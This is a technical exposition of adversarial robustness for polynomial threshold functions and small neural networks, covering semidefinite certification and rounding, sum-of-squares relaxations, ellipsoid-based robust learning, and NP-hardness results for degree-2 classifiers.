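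The radius grows by a factor of κ = O(√log n) because all n coordinates ẑᵢ have to be small at once. Each ẑᵢ is Gaussian with mean at most δ in size and standard deviation at most δ, so a single coordinate seldom exceeds a few multiples of δ. But the largest of the n deviations from the mean averages at most δ√(2 ln 2n), which is about 3.3δ for n = 100, 4.5δ for n = 10,000 and 5.4δ for n = 1,000,000.

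The same draw must have both a large g(ẑ) and small coordinates, which a good average alone does not guarantee. Awasthi and colleagues use the fact that a low-degree polynomial in Gaussian variables reaches its mean with at least some constant probability, whatever the number of variables. The coordinates exceed the bound with probability at most 1/n², so for large n a single draw meets both conditions with constant probability. Repeating the draw O(log(1/η)) times and keeping the best result reduces the failure probability to η.

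The method adapts algorithms by Nesterov and by Charikar and Wirth for quadratic programming, the problem of maximising a sum of terms aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ with i ≠ j over x in {−1, 1}ⁿ. They come within a factor O(log n) of the maximum. Scaling the radius by κ multiplies the value of a purely quadratic problem by κ², so a factor of log n in value corresponds to a factor of √log n in radius. A substantially smaller κ would therefore improve on the best known factor for quadratic programming. The hardness of quadratic programming also limits training.

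### A worked example

Consider the classifier sgn(−(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃) − 1) at the origin, where it gives −1. The adversary wants to maximise

g(z) = −(z₁z₂ + z₂z₃ + z₁z₃) − 1.

g is linear in each zᵢ when the other two coordinates are fixed, so it reaches its maximum over the cube at a corner. If all three coordinates of the corner have the same sign, g = −3δ² − 1. Otherwise exactly two do, so one product is δ², the other two are −δ², and g = δ² − 1. The maximum is therefore δ² − 1, which is negative for every δ below 1, so the classifier is robust at the origin for those δ. A linear approximation would be useless here because the gradient of g at the origin is zero.

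In the relaxation, all three pairs can disagree at once. Three vectors of length δ at angles of 120° have inner product −δ²/2 with each other, which gives g the value 1.5δ² − 1. No arrangement does better, as this identity shows:

1.5δ² + z₁z₂ + z₂z₃ + z₁z₃ = ½(z₁ + z₂ + z₃)² + ½(δ² − z₁²) + ½(δ² − z₂²) + ½(δ² − z₃²).

Every term on the right is nonnegative in the cube, and the same holds with vectors in place of numbers. The program therefore certifies the origin only for δ below √(2/3), or about 0.816. The classifier is still robust for δ between 0.816 and 1, but the program cannot confirm it.

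At δ = 0.9 the program's maximum is 0.215, so the algorithm moves on to rounding. The three vectors sum to zero, so ẑ₁ + ẑ₂ + ẑ₃ = 0 in every draw. One possible draw, (1.35, −0.675, −0.675), gives g a value of about 0.37 and the wrong label. This point lies outside the box, at 1.5 times its radius of 0.9, which the relaxed task permits. In this example, g(ẑ) reaches the program's maximum in about 37% of draws.

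The program also distinguishes the two points that the coefficient-space margin could not. For p(x) = x₁x₂ at (1, 1) it uses the identity

(1 + z₁)(1 + z₂) = ½(1 + z₁ + z₂)² + ½ − ½(z₁² + z₂²),

whose right side is at least ½ − δ² in the cube. It therefore certifies every radius below about 0.707, while the true distance is 1. At (0.1, 10) it certifies almost every radius up to the true distance of 0.1.

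Extra constraints can tighten the relaxation. Every z in the cube satisfies z₁z₂ + z₂z₃ + z₁z₃ ≥ −δ², and adding this inequality makes the relaxation exact for the three-variable classifier. The same inequality holds for any three coordinates and any choice of their signs, which gives about 320 million inequalities when n = 784.

### Degree 3 and above

A matrix of pairwise inner products has no entry for a cubic term such as z₁z₂z₃. The sum-of-squares hierarchy, which Jean Lasserre introduced in 2001, adds entries for such terms. It searches for identities like the two above. These prove g ≤ t on the cube by writing t − g as a sum of squares plus multiples of δ² − zᵢ², where each multiplier is also a sum of squares. Finding the smallest t provable by an identity of degree at most r is a semidefinite program. As r grows, this t converges to the true maximum of g, whatever the degree of g.

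The programs grow quickly with r. For n = 784, the matrix has 785 rows when r = 2 and 308,505 when r = 4. Known convergence rates guarantee little at such sizes. The best general bound, which Gribling and colleagues credit to Baldi and Slot, limits the error to a fraction of order d²n(log n)/r of the polynomial's range on the cube. It is informative only when r is well above n log n, which is more than 5,000 for n = 784. Gribling and colleagues prove a faster rate, of order (log r)/r², for getting within a fixed fraction of the range.

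A negative bound from the hierarchy certifies robustness for polynomials of any degree, but when the bound is positive, there is no general method for turning the solution into a nearby point that is wrongly labelled. Gaussian rounding fails at degree 3. If ẑ₁, ẑ₂ and ẑ₃ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, their product has mean zero whatever their correlations, so the cubic part of g averages to zero after rounding.

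Other methods work for homogeneous polynomials, whose terms all have the same degree. *Hardness and Approximation Results for $L_p$-Ball Constrained Homogeneous Polynomial Optimization Problems* (Hou and So, 2012) proves that maximising such a polynomial over the cube is NP-hard for every fixed degree d ≥ 3. It also gives a randomised polynomial-time algorithm that reaches at least a fraction of order (log n/n)^(d/2−1) of the maximum. For cubics, this is a factor of √(n/log n), which matches an earlier algorithm of Khot and Naor. *Computing the partition function of a polynomial on the Boolean cube* (2015) contrasts this cubic factor with the O(log n) factor for quadratics. *New SDP Roundings and Certifiable Approximation for Cubic Optimization* (Hsieh, Kothari and colleagues, 2023) matches the cubic factor by rounding a semidefinite program, which also gives a certified upper bound on the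 maximum.

For a homogeneous polynomial of degree d, these factors become smaller when restated as radii. Scaling z by t multiplies the polynomial's value by tᵈ, so a factor of √(n/log n) at degree 3 becomes κ of order (n/log n)^(1/6). For n = 10,000, ignoring constants, κ is about 3.2 at degree 3 and about 8.1 at degree 5 under the bound of Hou and So.

Even degrees have a further problem. Algorithms for homogeneous polynomials usually begin by decoupling, which replaces the repeated vector z with a separate vector for each factor. At odd degrees this changes the maximum by only a constant factor. Hsieh and colleagues use the polynomial Σxᵢ² − (Σxᵢ)² to show that the change can be much larger at even degrees. For 100 variables, its maximum over the corners of the cube with δ = 1 is 100, but the decoupled version reaches 9,900. With three variables, the same polynomial is twice −(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃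 + x₁x₃), the quadratic part of the worked example. Hou and So state their factor for all degrees from 3 up, but Hsieh and colleagues describe even degrees as an open question unless the goal is the largest absolute value. That exception does not cover an adversary, who needs a large value of a particular sign.

None of this covers PTFs in general, because g is the polynomial as seen from the test point. Even if p is homogeneous, g usually is not. Seen from (1, 1, 1), the cubic x₁x₂x₃ becomes

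z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂ + z₂z₃ + z₁z₃ + z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + 1.

When a polynomial has terms of several degrees, scaling up a point no longer guarantees a larger value. For example, g(z) = z − z³ − 0.3 is about 0.085 at z = 0.577, but falls to −0.685 when z is doubled. The degree-2 algorithm avoids this problem because its rounding never rescales a point and preserves the average of both the linear and quadratic terms.

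Lower-degree terms can weaken the guarantee, as in the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible in a 3SAT formula. A random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, and an assignment's gain over 7/8 is a cubic polynomial with linear and quadratic terms. Optimising the cubic part alone does not work, because the quadratic part may cancel the gain. For satisfiable formulas, Hsieh and colleagues add constraints that control the quadratic part and obtain a gain of order n^(−3/4), up to logarithmic factors. They leave open whether a gain of order n^(−1/2) is possible, which would match their result for homogeneous cubics.

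Awasthi and colleagues leave robust learning of general PTFs of degree 3 and above open, since their learner depends on this check.

### The 2019 test on neural networks

Awasthi and colleagues also applied the method to neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output max(t, 0) for an input t. Since max(t, 0) = (t + |t|)/2, the adversary's objective is a linear function plus some absolute values minus others. Each absolute value |t| with a plus sign can be written as the maximum of st over −1 ≤ s ≤ 1, which introduces products of the auxiliary variable s and the perturbation z. The program handles these products in the same way as the products in a quadratic. Absolute values with a minus sign need only linear constraints.

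Rounding is less reliable here. The auxiliary variables must stay between −1 and 1, so the algorithm shrinks their random parts and enlarges those of z by the same factor. This leaves the average of each product unchanged. But random fluctuations raise the average of an absolute value, so the terms with a minus sign can lose more than the relaxation predicts. Awasthi and colleagues' guarantee holds only under conditions on the program's solution, which one cannot check from the network before solving the program.

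They tested the method on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, as an attack on an adversarially trained network with 1,024 hidden units. They compared it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes small steps that increase the network's loss and returns to the box whenever a step leaves it.

| Radius δ | Images | Semidefinite attack succeeded on |
|---|---|---|
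| 0.3 | PGD succeeded (random sample) | 297 of 300 |
| 0.3 | PGD failed (random sample) | 244 of 800 |
| 0.01 | PGD succeeded (all) | 138 of 138 |
| 0.01 | PGD failed (100 with the closest top two outputs) | 45 of 100 |

At δ = 0.3, about 30% of the images that had withstood PGD were not robust. The attack targeted only the digit that the network ranked second, so a search over all digits might have found more non-robust images.

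The test provides little evidence about certification. Awasthi and colleagues ran the program at a much smaller radius (0.021 instead of 0.3, and 0.002 instead of 0.01) to keep the rounded points inside the permitted box, so a negative maximum would have certified only the smaller radius. Each program took about 200 seconds on a desktop computer, so checking all 10,000 MNIST test images against all nine wrong digits would have taken about 208 days. One reviewer asked for a comparison with exact verification methods, which are also slower than PGD but usually find more adversarial examples.

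### Semidefinite certification since then

Later work has concentrated on certifying neural networks, where each ReLU z = max(s, 0) is written as the equivalent quadratic constraints z ≥ 0, z ≥ s and z(z − s) = 0. Checking a network with any number of layers then means maximising a linear function under quadratic constraints, with a positive semidefinite matrix replacing the products as before. If the resulting maximum is negative, no allowed perturbation changes the image's label. If it is positive, the check is inconclusive and, unlike the degree-2 theorem, does not provide a wrongly labelled point within κδ.

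Tight certificates still take a lot of computation. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on an MNIST network with 500 hidden units at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. PGD failed to find an adversarial example for 90% of the images, so at most 90% could be robust.

| Method | Images certified | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Linear program | 12.31% | not given |
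| Second-order cone program | 52.31% | 0.31 |
| Semidefinite program | 86.15% | 329 |
| Cascade of all three | 86.15% | 45 |

The linear program bounds each ReLU separately. The second-order cone program adds selected products of variables and requires positive semidefiniteness only for 2 × 2 blocks of the matrix. The cascade starts with the methods that need less computation and uses the semidefinite program only for the wrong digits that those methods cannot rule out.

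For the three-variable classifier, requiring only the 2 × 2 blocks to be positive semidefinite allows each product to be as low as −δ² regardless of the others. The bound is then 3δ² − 1, which certifies the origin only for δ below about 0.577. Separate linear bounds on each product do no worse. The full semidefinite program certifies the origin up to δ = 0.816 because it constrains the three products jointly.

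How much the choice of method matters also depends on how the network was trained. For an MNIST network trained with the certification method CROWN-IBP, again at radius 0.1, Maleki and colleagues certified 94.33% of images with second-order cones, and a leading verifier without semidefinite constraints certified 93.67%. The PGD attack failed to change the label on 94.67% of images, so a tighter relaxation could have certified at most 0.34 percentage points more than the second-order cones did.

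Certifying a network with many classes normally takes a separate semidefinite program for each wrong class. Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, combine these into one program, with extra variables that select the most dangerous class. On a network for CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, they certified 121 of 139 images at about 35 minutes each. The faster of two earlier semidefinite methods took 20 hours on one image. The advantage is less clear with only ten classes. On one MNIST network, the combined program certified 71 of 100 images, compared with 56 for the earlier methods, but on a smaller network it certified 25 of 96, compared with 41.

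Ordinary semidefinite methods are also limited in practice to networks of about 10,000 neurons, according to *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper derives a quickly computed bound from a semidefinite program and uses it in bound propagation, which carries linear upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer. On a network with 65,000 neurons, this certified 63.5% of images, compared with at most 6% for earlier bound propagation methods. The gain is for ℓ2 attacks, because earlier methods loosen their bounds by enclosing the ℓ2 ball in a box whose corners are √n times as far from the center, and the new bound avoids that loss. For ℓ∞ attacks, the input set is already a box, so there is no such loss to avoid.

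The relaxation is exact in some special cases. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025) give conditions for exactness in single-layer networks in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*. When the inputs range over a box, their analysis reduces to the case of a single neuron if the weight matrix is diagonal, meaning each neuron depends on only one input. Exactness can fail even for a simple classifier whose variables interact, such as sgn(−(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃) − 1).

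## Training a robust polynomial classifier

Training a robust polynomial classifier means finding coefficients that give the right label throughout the box around every training example. Awasthi and colleagues reduce this search to the check at a single point. That check enlarges the box by a factor κ, and the learner's radius shrinks by the same factor.

### Learning with approximation factor κ

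Awasthi and colleagues call a class of PTFs κ-approximately robustly learnable if there is a polynomial-time learner that, whenever some f\* in the class has err_δ(f\*) = 0, outputs with probability at least 1 − η an f in the class with err_(δ/κ)(f) ≤ ε. If no such f\* exists, the learner may output anything. The same learner must work for every distribution and all positive ε, δ and η, so κ may grow with n but may not depend on δ or on the data. When κ is very large, the required radius δ/κ is close to zero and the task is close to ordinary learning, which a linear program solves in polynomial time for any fixed degree.

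### A convex program with infinitely many constraints

At a fixed point, the value of a polynomial is linear in its coefficients. In one dimension with d = 2, for example, p(x) = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x², so p(0.7) = c₀ + 0.7c₁ + 0.49c₂. Each perturbed copy xᵢ + z of a training example therefore gives one linear constraint on the k coefficients:

yᵢp(xᵢ + z) > 0.

Robust fitting imposes this constraint for every example i and every z in the box. The polynomials that satisfy all the constraints form a convex set, because if two polynomials have the right sign at a point, so does their average.

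The box contains infinitely many points, so the learner cannot list all the constraints. For a halfspace, it was enough to check the worst corner of each box, but for polynomials of degree d ≥ 2 the worst point need not be a corner. For example, if p(x) = x² − 0.01 and δ = 0.3, the box around a positive example at 0.1 runs from −0.2 to 0.4, and p is positive at both ends but negative at 0.

Awasthi and colleagues write the program with one extra variable rᵢ per example, which bounds how far an adversary can lower yᵢp:

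yᵢp(xᵢ) > rᵢ, and rᵢ ≥ yᵢ(p(xᵢ) − p(xᵢ + z)) for every z in the box.

Eliminating rᵢ gives back the constraints above.

A small example has a positive point at 0 and negative points at −1 and 1. No halfspace fits these labels. The polynomial 0.25 − x² changes sign at ±0.5, halfway between the examples, so it is robust for every δ below 0.5. No classifier is robust at δ = 0.5, because the point 0.5 lies in the boxes around both 0 and 1 and would need both labels.

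Now let δ = 0.3 and consider the candidate 0.81 − x². It labels all three examples correctly, but its boundary is at ±0.9. In the box around 1, which runs from 0.7 to 1.3, its largest value is 0.81 − 0.49 = 0.32, at x = 0.7. The candidate labels that point +1 when the label should be −1. The learner responds by adding the constraint p(0.7) < 0, or

c₀ + 0.7c₁ + 0.49c₂ < 0.

This rules out the candidate, while 0.25 − x² satisfies it with a value of −0.24. At δ = 0.3, a polynomial t − x² is a solution exactly when 0.09 ≤ t < 0.49.

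### The ellipsoid method

The ellipsoid method finds a point in a convex set when the constraints come to light one at a time. It needs only a separation oracle, as *Convex Optimization* (2014) explains. Here the space has k dimensions, one per coefficient, and each point in it is a polynomial. Multiplying a polynomial by a positive number does not change the classifier, so the search can stay inside a ball around the origin. The method starts with an ellipsoid that contains this ball and repeats three steps:

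1. Test the polynomial at the centre of the ellipsoid, and stop if it satisfies every constraint.
2. Otherwise, take a constraint that it violates. All solutions lie on one side of a hyperplane through the centre.
3. Replace the ellipsoid with the smallest one that contains the half on that side.

In one dimension an ellipsoid is an interval. Suppose the learner considers only polynomials t − x² and starts with t between 0 and 1.62. The first candidate, at the centre of this interval, is 0.81 − x². The constraint at 0.7 requires every solution to have t below 0.81. The next interval therefore runs from 0 to 0.81, and the next candidate is 0.405 − x². Its boundary is at about ±0.636, which is robust at δ = 0.3, so the method stops after one cut.

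In k dimensions, each cut shrinks the volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(2k)). Shrinking the volume from that of a ball of radius R to that of a ball of radius r therefore takes at most 2k² ln(R/r) cuts. With n = 10, d = 2 and R/r = one million, k is 66 and the bound is about 120,000 cuts. With the same d and R/r, k is 308,505 for images with 784 pixels, and the bound is about 2.6 × 10¹² cuts. Any method that learns about the set only through such cuts needs at least order k log(R/r) of them, according to *An Improved Cutting Plane Method for Convex Optimization, Convex-Concave Games* (2020). Later methods use fewer cuts than the ellipsoid method because they keep more information about previous cuts.

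How small r has to be depends on the data. Suppose some robust polynomial, scaled to fit in the ball, stays at least μ away from zero on all the boxes. Its coefficients can then change by an amount proportional to μ without losing robustness, so the number of cuts grows with log(1/μ). Awasthi and colleagues assume a polynomial bound T on the number of cuts without deriving it. For halfspaces, Montasser and colleagues account for the dependence on the data by including the number of bits in the data and the solution in their running time.

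### An approximate check as the oracle

The ellipsoid method needs a violated constraint whenever the candidate is not a solution. At degree 2, finding one exactly is NP-hard. The approximate check can take its place if the learner runs it on a smaller box than the one in the program. For each candidate p, the learner proceeds as follows:

1. It tests whether p labels every training example correctly. A mistake is already a violated constraint.
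2. For each example i, it runs the check at radius δ/κ on the polynomial yᵢ(p(xᵢ) − p(xᵢ + z)), with z as the variable.
3. If the check finds a perturbation ẑ for which p labels xᵢ + ẑ wrongly, the learner uses yᵢp(xᵢ + ẑ) > 0 as the next cut.
4. If the check finds nothing for any example, the learner outputs p.

The check starts with a box of radius δ/κ but may enlarge it by a factor of κ, so ẑ can be as large as δ. Since ẑ still lies in the box of the original program, every δ-robust polynomial satisfies the new constraint, and no cut removes one. But when the check finds no such ẑ, it certifies only the smaller box, so the learner loses a factor of κ and its output is robust at radius δ/κ.

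In the one-dimensional example an exact check is easy, but suppose the learner had only an approximate one with κ = 1.5. At δ = 0.3, it would run the check at radius 0.2:

| Candidate | Boundary | Robust below radius | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 − x² | ±0.5 | 0.5 | always accepted |
| 0.6 − x² | ±0.775 | 0.225 | accepted or cut |
| 0.81 − x² | ±0.9 | 0.1 | always cut |

The check may or may not find a wrong label near the boundary of 0.6 − x², because the nearest one is between 0.2 and 0.3 away from an example. Either result is harmless, because the candidate is robust enough to output and cutting it removes none of the 0.3-robust polynomials.

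The semidefinite check is randomised, and a run may call it mT times, so Awasthi and colleagues set the failure probability of each call to η/(mT). This adds little work, because the number of random draws grows only with the logarithm of mT/η. With η = 0.01, 1,000 examples and 120,000 cuts, each call needs about five times as many draws as a single check with failure probability η.

### The theorem and its three conditions

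The argument does not depend on the degree. Awasthi and colleagues prove that a class of PTFs is κ-approximately robustly learnable whenever it meets three conditions:

- **Combinations.** If sgn(f) and sgn(g) are in the class, so is sgn(af + bg + c) for all numbers a, b and c. This makes the set of candidates convex.
- **Shifts.** If sgn(g(x)) is in the class, so is sgn(g(x + b)) for every vector b. The learner needs this because it checks p as a polynomial in the perturbation z, with the training point as the new origin.
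- **An efficient check.** A polynomial-time algorithm solves the relaxed checking problem with factor κ for every g in the class and every radius.

The ellipsoid argument gives a classifier that makes no robust mistakes on the sample at radius δ/κ. A sample-size lemma in the same paper extends this guarantee to new examples.

PTFs of any fixed degree meet the first two conditions. At degree 1 the check is exact, so κ = 1. A reviewer of the paper by Awasthi and colleagues called this case easy because it amounts to maximising a margin, and the linear program for halfspaces solves it without the ellipsoid method. At degree 2 the semidefinite check gives κ = O(√log n). For 784 pixels, the random rounding typically stretches the box by a factor of about 4. With κ = 4, a user who wants robustness at radius 0.05 must run the learner at δ = 0.2, and the guarantee applies only if some degree-2 PTF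 is robust at 0.2. The output may be more robust than guaranteed, and the user can test this by repeating the check at larger radii.

The theorem also covers some classes of higher degree, such as the polynomials of the form q₁(x₁) + … + qₙ(xₙ), which have no products of different variables. Combinations and shifts of these polynomials keep this form. Maximizing one over a box splits into n one-variable problems, and the learner can solve each by comparing the values of qᵢ at the ends of an interval and at the points where its derivative is zero. These classifiers therefore have κ = 1 at every fixed degree. The class includes the unit disc, sgn(1 − x₁² − x₂²), but not sgn(x₁x₂).

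### Certificates inside the program

At degree 2, a single semidefinite program can replace the ellipsoid search. The semidefinite check certifies a box by means of an identity whose terms are all nonnegative there. These identities are linear in the coefficients of p, so a learner can search for p and for one identity per training example at the same time. For p(x) = 0.25 − x² and δ = 0.3, the identities at the examples 0 and 1 are

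p(z) = 0.16 + (0.09 − z²),

−p(1 + z) = 0.24 + (10/3)(z + 0.3)² + (7/3)(0.09 − z²).

When |z| ≤ 0.3, every term on the right is nonnegative, so p is at least 0.16 in the box around 0 and at most −0.24 in the box around 1. By symmetry, p is also at most −0.24 in the box around −1.

This program succeeds under the same assumption as the theorem. If a degree-2 PTF is robust on the sample at radius δ, it must have such identities at radius δ/κ, because otherwise the rounding step would produce a wrongly labelled point within δ. The factor κ is the same as in the theorem, but the learner no longer needs random draws. For n = 10 and 1,000 examples, the program has 66 coefficients and 1,000 matrices with 11 rows each. The bound for the ellipsoid search was 120,000 cuts with up to 1,000 checks each, or 120 million small semidefinite programs.

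### If no robust classifier exists

If no PTF in the class is δ-robust on the sample, the ellipsoid search may still find a candidate that passes the check at radius δ/κ. In the one-dimensional example, no classifier is robust at δ = 0.6, but with κ = 1.5 the check runs at radius 0.4, and 0.25 − x² may pass. Such an output is as good as any other, because the check has certified it on the sample and the sample-size lemma does not require a perfect classifier to exist.

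Otherwise the ellipsoid keeps shrinking until its volume falls below the chosen limit, and the learner reports failure. This failure does not quite prove that no robust classifier exists. As *Vanishing Ideals and the Computational Tractability of Sum-of-Squares over Boolean Domains* (2026) points out, a small final ellipsoid only limits the volume of the solution set, which may be thin but nonempty.

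*On finding exact solutions of linear programs in the oracle model* (2026) proves that after order k² log(k/ε) cuts, the method has either found a solution or can identify one of its cuts in whose direction the solution set, inside the unit ball, is at most ε wide. In robust fitting, each cut comes from one perturbed training point. Solutions can be scaled down towards the zero polynomial, so a narrow width means that every robust polynomial in the ball is nearly zero at that point. A failed run therefore identifies a training example that any robust polynomial in the ball can classify only by a small margin.

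The user can often also prove that no δ-robust PTF of degree at most d exists. The cuts are a finite list of labelled points, and it is enough to show with a linear program that no polynomial of degree at most d labels them all correctly. For example, at δ = 0.6 the search might produce a cut at 0.45, which must be negative because it is within 0.6 of the negative example at 1, and another at 0.55, which must be positive because it is within 0.6 of the positive example at 0. The label would then have to change three times between 0 and 1, but a degree-2 PTF can change it at most twice.

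The method can fail even when a good imperfect classifier exists. In the earlier example with δ = 0.3, adding a fourth example at 0.1 with the wrong label, −1, imposes the constraint p(0.1) < 0. This rules out 0.25 − x², although that polynomial is robust on the other three examples. The proof requires the target to satisfy every constraint, so one wrong label is enough to invalidate it. Letting the learner ignore a few constraints does not fix the method, because the polynomials that satisfy all but one constraint form a union of convex sets, which is usually not convex.

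The promise can also fail on data with no wrong labels. A second reviewer gave the example of decision lists (chains of if-then rules) over binary inputs. A halfspace can represent any such list, but for some lists the weights have to grow exponentially along the chain. The radius at which the halfspace is robust then shrinks exponentially, so it fails to be robust even at a small fixed δ. The reviewer thought the degree-2 result was fairly restrictive because it requires both zero robust error and an output from the same class. Awasthi and colleagues agree that efficient robust learning without the promise is an important open problem.

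### What is missing at degree 3

Degree-3 PTFs meet the first two conditions, so with an efficient check, even one with a large κ, the theorem would give a learner. The known algorithms for homogeneous cubics do not qualify, because homogeneous cubics fail the condition on shifts, and closing the class under shifts and combinations gives every polynomial of degree at most 3.

At degree 3, a learner can still write certificates into a semidefinite program, using squares of quadratic polynomials in the identities. Any classifier the program returns is robust on the sample. However, no κ is known for which the program must succeed at radius δ/κ whenever a δ-robust PTF exists, so the user could conclude very little from a failure.

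For such certificates, κ would have to grow faster than it does at degree 2. Hsieh and colleagues cite random homogeneous cubics for which sum-of-squares programs of any fixed degree overestimate the maximum by a factor of order n^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors. The value of a homogeneous cubic grows with the cube of the radius, so a check that matches the program's value requires κ of at least order n^(1/12). That eventually exceeds √log n, though it is only about 2.2 for n = 10,000. Their own algorithm for homogeneous cubics comes within a factor of order √(n/t) of the maximum in time 2^O(t) · poly(n), so increasing t improves the accuracy but lengthens the running time.

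Work from 2026 has not supplied the missing check. *An Argmax Principle for Sum-of-Squares Relaxations on the Sphere* (Jeronimo, Wu and Xu, 2026) gives a shorter proof of a known guarantee that, for polynomials of any fixed degree d, sum-of-squares programs of degree r come within a factor of order (n/r)^(d/2−1) of the maximum. However, this guarantee is for a Euclidean sphere instead of a box. *Squared polynomial approximation kernels for the hypercube* (2026) covers the box and allows terms of every degree up to d, but its theorem applies only when r/log₂ r is at least a constant times n²d². The paper bounds that constant by 540, and with this value r must exceed 11 million when n = 10 and d = 3.

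Lange and colleagues faced the same problem for Euclidean perturbations, since finding the range of a polynomial on a ball is also NP-hard. They avoid the check by adding a coordinate to the polynomial and constraining the polynomial's gradient so that the added coordinate yields bounds on the range. The learner searches only among polynomials that come with approximate certificates. Their guarantee requires Gaussian data, and the learner is improper, so the result does not make degree-3 PTFs learnable in the sense of Awasthi and colleagues.

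## Why training is hard from degree 2

Awasthi and colleagues give a learner for robust degree-2 PTFs that loses a factor κ of order √log n in the radius. They also show that, under standard computational assumptions, some loss is unavoidable for a proper learner that must report failure whenever it finds no robust classifier.

### Hard to check, easy to learn

Checking a degree-2 PTF at a point is NP-hard, but this alone does not make learning hard. In the maximum-cut example, the hard problem was to check one particular classifier at the origin. A learner whose only training example is the origin, with label +1, can ignore that classifier and output the constant +1, which is robust at every radius.

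Even with more data, many PTFs may still fit the sample, and the learner can choose one whose robustness is easy to check, such as one with no products of different variables. A proof of hardness therefore needs a sample for which a robust PTF exists only if one particular polynomial is robust.

### A test point for a quadratic form

Awasthi and colleagues start from quadratic programming with the objective xᵀAx, where A is a symmetric matrix with zeros on its diagonal. Let M be the maximum of xᵀAx over the corners of the cube, where every coordinate of x is −1 or 1. Because the diagonal is zero, xᵀAx is linear in each coordinate when the others are fixed, so M is also the maximum over the whole cube. Deciding whether M is below a given number s is NP-hard.

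The reduction adds one coordinate z and uses the classifier sgn(xᵀAx − z). Its boundary is the surface z = xᵀAx, with label −1 above it and +1 below. Multiplying A and s by the same positive number does not change the problem, so we can assume s = 1/δ. The sample contains the test point (x, z) = (0, 2δ) with label −1.

In the box of radius δ around this point, z is at least δ and xᵀAx is at most δ²M. The classifier therefore keeps the label −1 throughout the box exactly when δ²M < δ, which means M < s. For δ = 0.1 and s = 10, a form with M = 5 reaches 0.05 in the box, below the lowest z of 0.1. A form with M = 20 reaches 0.2, so an adversary can change the label.

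### Pairs of points that determine the polynomial

If the sample contained only the test point, the learner could still output the constant −1. The sample therefore also contains pairs of points on opposite sides of the surface.

For example, take the form x₁x₂ and δ = 0.5. The point (3, 2, 6) lies on the surface z = x₁x₂. Shifting each coordinate by 0.5 gives the pair (2.5, 1.5, 6.5), with label −1, and (3.5, 2.5, 5.5), with label +1. In the box around the first point, x₁x₂ is at most 6 and z is at least 6. In the box around the second, x₁x₂ is at least 6 and z is at most 6. The classifier sgn(x₁x₂ − z) is therefore robust at both points, if we ignore the tie at (3, 2, 6), the corner where the two boxes meet.

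Any other polynomial that is robust at both points is negative inside one box and positive inside the other, so it must be zero at the shared corner. This gives one linear equation in its coefficients. A degree-2 polynomial in three variables has 10 coefficients, so nine independent equations determine it up to a constant factor. Since x₁x₂ − z satisfies all of them, no other degree-2 polynomial is robust on the sample.

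A degree-2 polynomial in n + 1 variables has C(n+3, 2) coefficients. Awasthi and colleagues choose the corners at random on the surface, mostly far from the origin, so that the pairs work as in the example. With slightly more than (n + 1)² pairs, xᵀAx − z is the only polynomial left, up to a constant factor. The pairs and the test point together form a sample on which a δ-robust degree-2 PTF exists exactly when M < s.

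### Hardness at the full radius

Suppose a polynomial-time learner with κ = 1 either outputs a robust degree-2 PTF or reports that none exists. Running it on this sample would decide whether M < s. So no such learner exists unless NP = RP, that is, unless efficient randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP.

Repeating the construction extends the result to learners that may fail on a constant fraction of the data. The larger sample has n³ copies of the test point and n³ pairs, or 3n³ points in all. A PTF with robust error 1/4 fails on 0.75n³ of them, so it must succeed on at least one copy of the test point and on both points of at least n³/4 pairs. For large n, these pairs are more than enough to determine the polynomial.

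The theorem states that unless NP = RP, for every constant ε below 1/4, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish between distributions for which some degree-2 PTF has zero δ-robust error and distributions for which every degree-2 PTF has δ-robust error above ε. The counting argument works for any constant error below 1/3 but no further, because the constant classifier −1 is robustly correct on two thirds of the points.

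Awasthi and colleagues claim hardness for higher degrees but prove it only for degree 2. At κ = 1, the argument extends to any fixed degree if the sample has enough pairs. A polynomial that is robust on all the pairs must be a multiple of xᵀAx − z and change sign across the surface xᵀAx = z, so it fails at the test point whenever xᵀAx − z does.

### Why a factor of g becomes √g

With κ > 1, the learner's output only has to be robust at the smaller radius ηδ, where η = 1/κ. Proving hardness then requires a quadratic problem that is hard even to approximate. Suppose it is hard to distinguish M < s from M > gs, for some gap g > 1.

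If M < s, the classifier sgn(xᵀAx − z) is δ-robust at the test point, as before. If M > gs, consider the box of radius ηδ around the same point. Scaling x by η scales the quadratic form by η², so its maximum in this box is η²δ²M, which is more than η²gδ. The lowest z in the box is (2 − η)δ. The adversary still succeeds if η²g is at least 2 − η, which holds for η = √(2/g).

| M | Largest radius at which the classifier is robust | Loss relative to δ |
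|---|---|---|
| s | δ | 1 |
| 4s | 0.59δ | 1.7 |
| 100s | 0.14δ | 7.3 |
| 10,000s | 0.014δ | 71 |

The sample must now also exclude other polynomials that are robust only at radius ηδ. At that radius the boxes of a pair no longer touch, so the pairs do not determine the polynomial exactly. For this case, Awasthi and colleagues use a different sample of about 6n² points in five groups. One group includes (0, 1) with label −1 and (0, −1) with label +1. A polynomial without a linear term in z has the same value at both points, so any polynomial that fits both labels must have that term. Points with one nonzero coordinate in x limit the coefficients of xᵢ² and xᵢz, and points with two limit the coefficients of xᵢxⱼ.

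As printed, the lemma about this sample is too weak for the step that uses it. It guarantees only that the coefficient of xᵢxⱼ is between about a quarter of its intended size and twice that size. Changing coefficients within this range can change the maximum of a quadratic form by much more than a constant factor. Suppose there are 100 terms of size 1 and, at the best corner, 55 are positive and 45 are negative, for a total of 10. Multiplying the positive terms by 9/11 reduces that total to zero.

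Placing pairs of points much further from the origin fixes the step. The points in each pair stay 2δ apart in each coordinate, while the values of the quadratic form grow with the square of the distance from the origin. The relative error in the coefficients can therefore be as small as the proof requires, and Awasthi and colleagues remark that their argument for pairs can still work with small errors. Linear terms in x may remain, but they only help the adversary, who can replace x by −x to make their sum positive without changing the quadratic form.

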